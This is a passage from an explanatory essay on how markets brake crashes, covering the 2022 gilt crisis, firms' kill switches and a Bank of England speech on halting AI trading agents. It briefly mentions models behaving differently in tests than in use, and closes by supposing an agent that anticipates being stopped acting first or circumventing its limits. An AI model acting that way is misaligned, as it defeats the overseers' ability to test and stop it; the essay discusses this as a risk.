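Exchanges can also cancel trades. After the halts of March 2020, they cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had gone through too late. They can do this because a trade is an entry in a record, and an exchange can restore the old entry if it acts before the parties have done too much with the money. But in 2010 the threat of cancellation discouraged people from buying shares that were obviously too cheap.

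Such buyers end most crashes. On 24 August 2015 Paul Schatz, who runs an investment firm, saw funds down 40% although their underlying shares hadn't started trading. He told InvestmentNews that he recognised a flash crash and tried to buy, but prices rebounded before he could type his orders. He was too slow because others had already bought, expecting to make money, without anyone asking them to stabilise the market.

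This brake depends on buyers who have cash, a rough idea of what the asset is worth, and some confidence in the prices they see. Markets Media's *SEC Eyes LULD* reports a conference speaker's warning that a fund can trade far from its implied value if the underlying market becomes disorderly or the firms that normally keep the fund's price in line with that value withdraw. Buyers may also hold back when they expect much more forced selling, however cheap the asset already is. At that point, the last remaining brake is usually intervention by a central bank.

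### How falling prices become economic harm

Unlike investors without debts, those who have borrowed often can't wait for prices to recover, because their lenders ask for more collateral as soon as prices fall. In September 2022 these demands nearly caused a crisis in gilts, the British government bonds that are normally among the safest investments in the country.

Many British pension funds own gilts through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts. This is meant to be cautious, because gilt prices and the present cost of pensions due decades from now move together when long-term interest rates change. Cunliffe (2022), a letter to Parliament from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes how the arrangement went wrong.

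Suppose an LDI fund holds gilts worth 100 and has borrowed 50, leaving a cushion of 50. If gilt prices fall by 30%, its gilts are worth 70, it still owes 50, and its cushion is only 20. To get back to holding gilts worth twice its cushion, it has to either sell 30 of gilts and repay most of the loan, or get another 15 from the pension funds behind it. If neither happens and the gilts lose another 20 in value, the cushion is gone and the lender takes the gilts.

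On Friday 23 September the government announced a plan for economic growth that alarmed investors. The yield on 30-year gilts rose by 160 basis points in a few days as their price fell. Before that week, the largest rise in a single day since 2000 had been 29 basis points, and stress tests had generally covered rises of at most 100. Large pension funds could send money to their LDI funds quickly, but small ones, which invested together in pooled funds, often could not. Some LDI funds tried to sell gilts and found no buyers.

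By Monday evening fund managers were warning of forced sales totalling at least £50 billion, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. On Tuesday they said several funds would probably have to start winding up the next morning. Banks would then have sold the gilts they held as collateral, which would have lowered prices further and used up other funds' reserves against losses.

The Bank's staff worked through the night and announced on Wednesday that it would buy gilts. The 30-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day. In its first six auctions the Bank was ready to buy £30 billion but bought only £3.7 billion, so the promise to buy seems to have calmed the market more than the purchases did. On 10 October it also began to lend against a wider range of collateral, as Cunliffe (2022) explained in a second letter.

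The pension funds were short of cash on the day, but they were not necessarily poorer. Higher interest rates had reduced the value of the pensions they owed, often by more than their investments had lost. Firms had a similar shortage in 1987, when they owed money in one market while waiting to be paid in another.

Cunliffe feared that the damage would reach people who had never bought a gilt. Gilt yields affect what households and companies pay to borrow, and banks that are losing money on collateral lend less. How close Britain came to this is uncertain. The £50 billion figure came from fund managers who badly wanted help, and the Bank was defending its own decision. But the yields and the failed sales are on record, and they make the danger believable.

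This did not require fast or clever software. The only inputs to the loan contracts were the price of the gilts and the size of the debt. The slump took days, which gave the Bank time to respond, but it also gave lenders time to demand their money, which the crash of 2010 did not.

### When one firm's caution harms the market

Perrow doubted that more safeguards would prevent normal accidents. Each safeguard adds parts that can interact in ways nobody planned, and it may make people overconfident. Researchers who studied high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, are more hopeful. These organisations have long safety records despite dangerous work. They look hard for small failures, distrust simple explanations, and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank.

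Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, ask which side is right about markets. They draw on 189 interviews across the industry and on fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm whose programs use machine learning to develop their own trading strategies. In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both cables carrying the firm's high-speed link to America. The programs kept trading because they ran on a server beside the exchange near Chicago, but staff in London could no longer watch them closely. The staff tried a slower monitoring tool, decided it wasn't good enough, and used the kill switch to cancel the firm's orders and leave the market.

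Other firms routinely stop trading when they are losing too much money. Tyler Capital stopped merely because it couldn't see well enough what was happening, which is an impressive example of high reliability. But stopping took almost 30 minutes. Staff would probably have moved faster if the programs had been misbehaving, though Knight was nearly ruined in 45 minutes.

Min and Borch's more important finding is that good practice at one firm can harm everyone else. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange's public price data for some shares was more than 20 seconds late. Many firms' programs compared this data with a faster private feed and stopped trading when the two differed. Each firm was right not to trade on data it couldn't trust, but together they removed bids from a falling market. The regulators thought these pauses played a minor part, while Min and Borch side with later researchers who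 think they mattered more. Their general point doesn't depend on who is right about the pauses, because market makers also withdrew for other sensible reasons in 2010, 2014 and 2016.

One remedy would be to require market makers to stay in the market. Min and Borch found that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had a similar rule, but excused them when prices were extremely volatile, which is when other traders need them most. But a stricter duty would conflict with the kill switch, because a firm that can't see what its programs are doing ought to stop trading.

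High-reliability theory seems right about accidents that start inside one firm, such as Knight's. Perrow's view fits the withdrawals better, because no amount of care within each firm would have prevented them. Min and Borch recommend both good practice and rules for the whole market. They can't show how much either would help, because their example, Tyler Capital, is a single firm that had adopted good practice more fully than most and was proud enough of it to agree to be named.

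The safeguards that helped differed from the others more in whom they stopped than in their number. The five-second pause in 2010 stopped both buyers and sellers, while firms' own pauses that afternoon and the 2016 halt in sterling futures stopped only part of the trading.

### Kill switches for trading agents

In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asks whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". This is still a research question. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of AI agents make them trade alike. Another possibility is to include public goals, such as market stability, in the agents' objectives.

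In her speech, Breeden calls the most familiar safeguard, having a person approve each action, "unlikely to be realistic" for everything agents do. For example, an agent that sends one order a second sends 28,800 in an eight-hour day. Someone who spends ten seconds on each order can check 2,880 in that time, so each agent would need ten people doing nothing else. After a few hours, they might well be approving orders as carelessly as Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings.

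A kill switch avoids this problem, because a person has to decide only once. But if a regulator disables a faulty model that many firms use, they all leave the market together, and the remaining traders may find no bids. Halting trading for everyone would be safer, at least for a short time. A person or program must also notice the fault. Chen suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price alone. This could prevent needless halts, but disorder is harder to define than a 7% fall, and a rule that needs a committee's judgement will be slow.

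So far, few firms let agents trade by themselves, which leaves time to try these ideas in simulations first. Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in use, as a reason for caution about such simulations.

### Brakes for systems that can't pause

Most of the market's brakes depend on features that other systems lack:

| Brake | Why it works in markets | What happens elsewhere |
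|---|---|---|
| A common halt | Exchanges can stop everyone, and 15 minutes without trading harms few people | Stopping a power grid is a blackout, and no authority can pause two armies |
| Cancelled trades | A trade is an entry in a record | Nobody can cancel a death or a missile strike |
| Outside buyers | People make money by correcting a wrong price | Usually nobody is waiting with spare equipment in the hope of a profit |
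| A central bank | It can create as much of its own money as it needs | Nobody can create transformers or hospital beds overnight |
| Limits on each order | The owner can set them beforehand | They work in much the same way |

Limits set beforehand are therefore the easiest safeguard to apply outside trading. Examples include capping what Boeing's redesigned software can do, requiring two independent sensors to agree, and leaving the warning system unconnected to the missiles. None of these depends on a halt, a refund or a rescuer.

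Such limits do little against a cascade in which every part stays within its own limits, as happened in the Treasury market in 2014 and, for the most part, in Spain. In these cases the grid or the market needs spare capacity that responds automatically, as Spain's reactors could have if operators hadn't had to connect them by hand. Spare capacity costs money even in years without an accident, and a competitive firm has little reason to pay for the share that protects others, so somebody usually has to require it.

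When harm can't be undone the way trades can be cancelled, institutions have to limit it by preparing for recovery. Breeden asks whether important financial firms should keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems from nothing after a cyberattack. She also cites a Ukrainian scheme from 2022 as a model for letting one bank take over another's basic functions. Hospitals and water companies could prepare in similar ways. Shorter outages would kill fewer people, but these preparations wouldn't save those who die in the first few minutes.

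All of these limits are easier to design for a program that takes no account of them. Knight's program would have obeyed a position limit because it couldn't do anything else. Investors in Shanghai made the circuit breaker fail by rushing to sell before it closed the market, though they weren't trying to defeat it. An agent that can predict when people will stop it, and has a goal that being stopped would frustrate, has the same reason to act first. A limit restrains such an agent only to the extent that the agent is prevented from changing it or finding a way around it.
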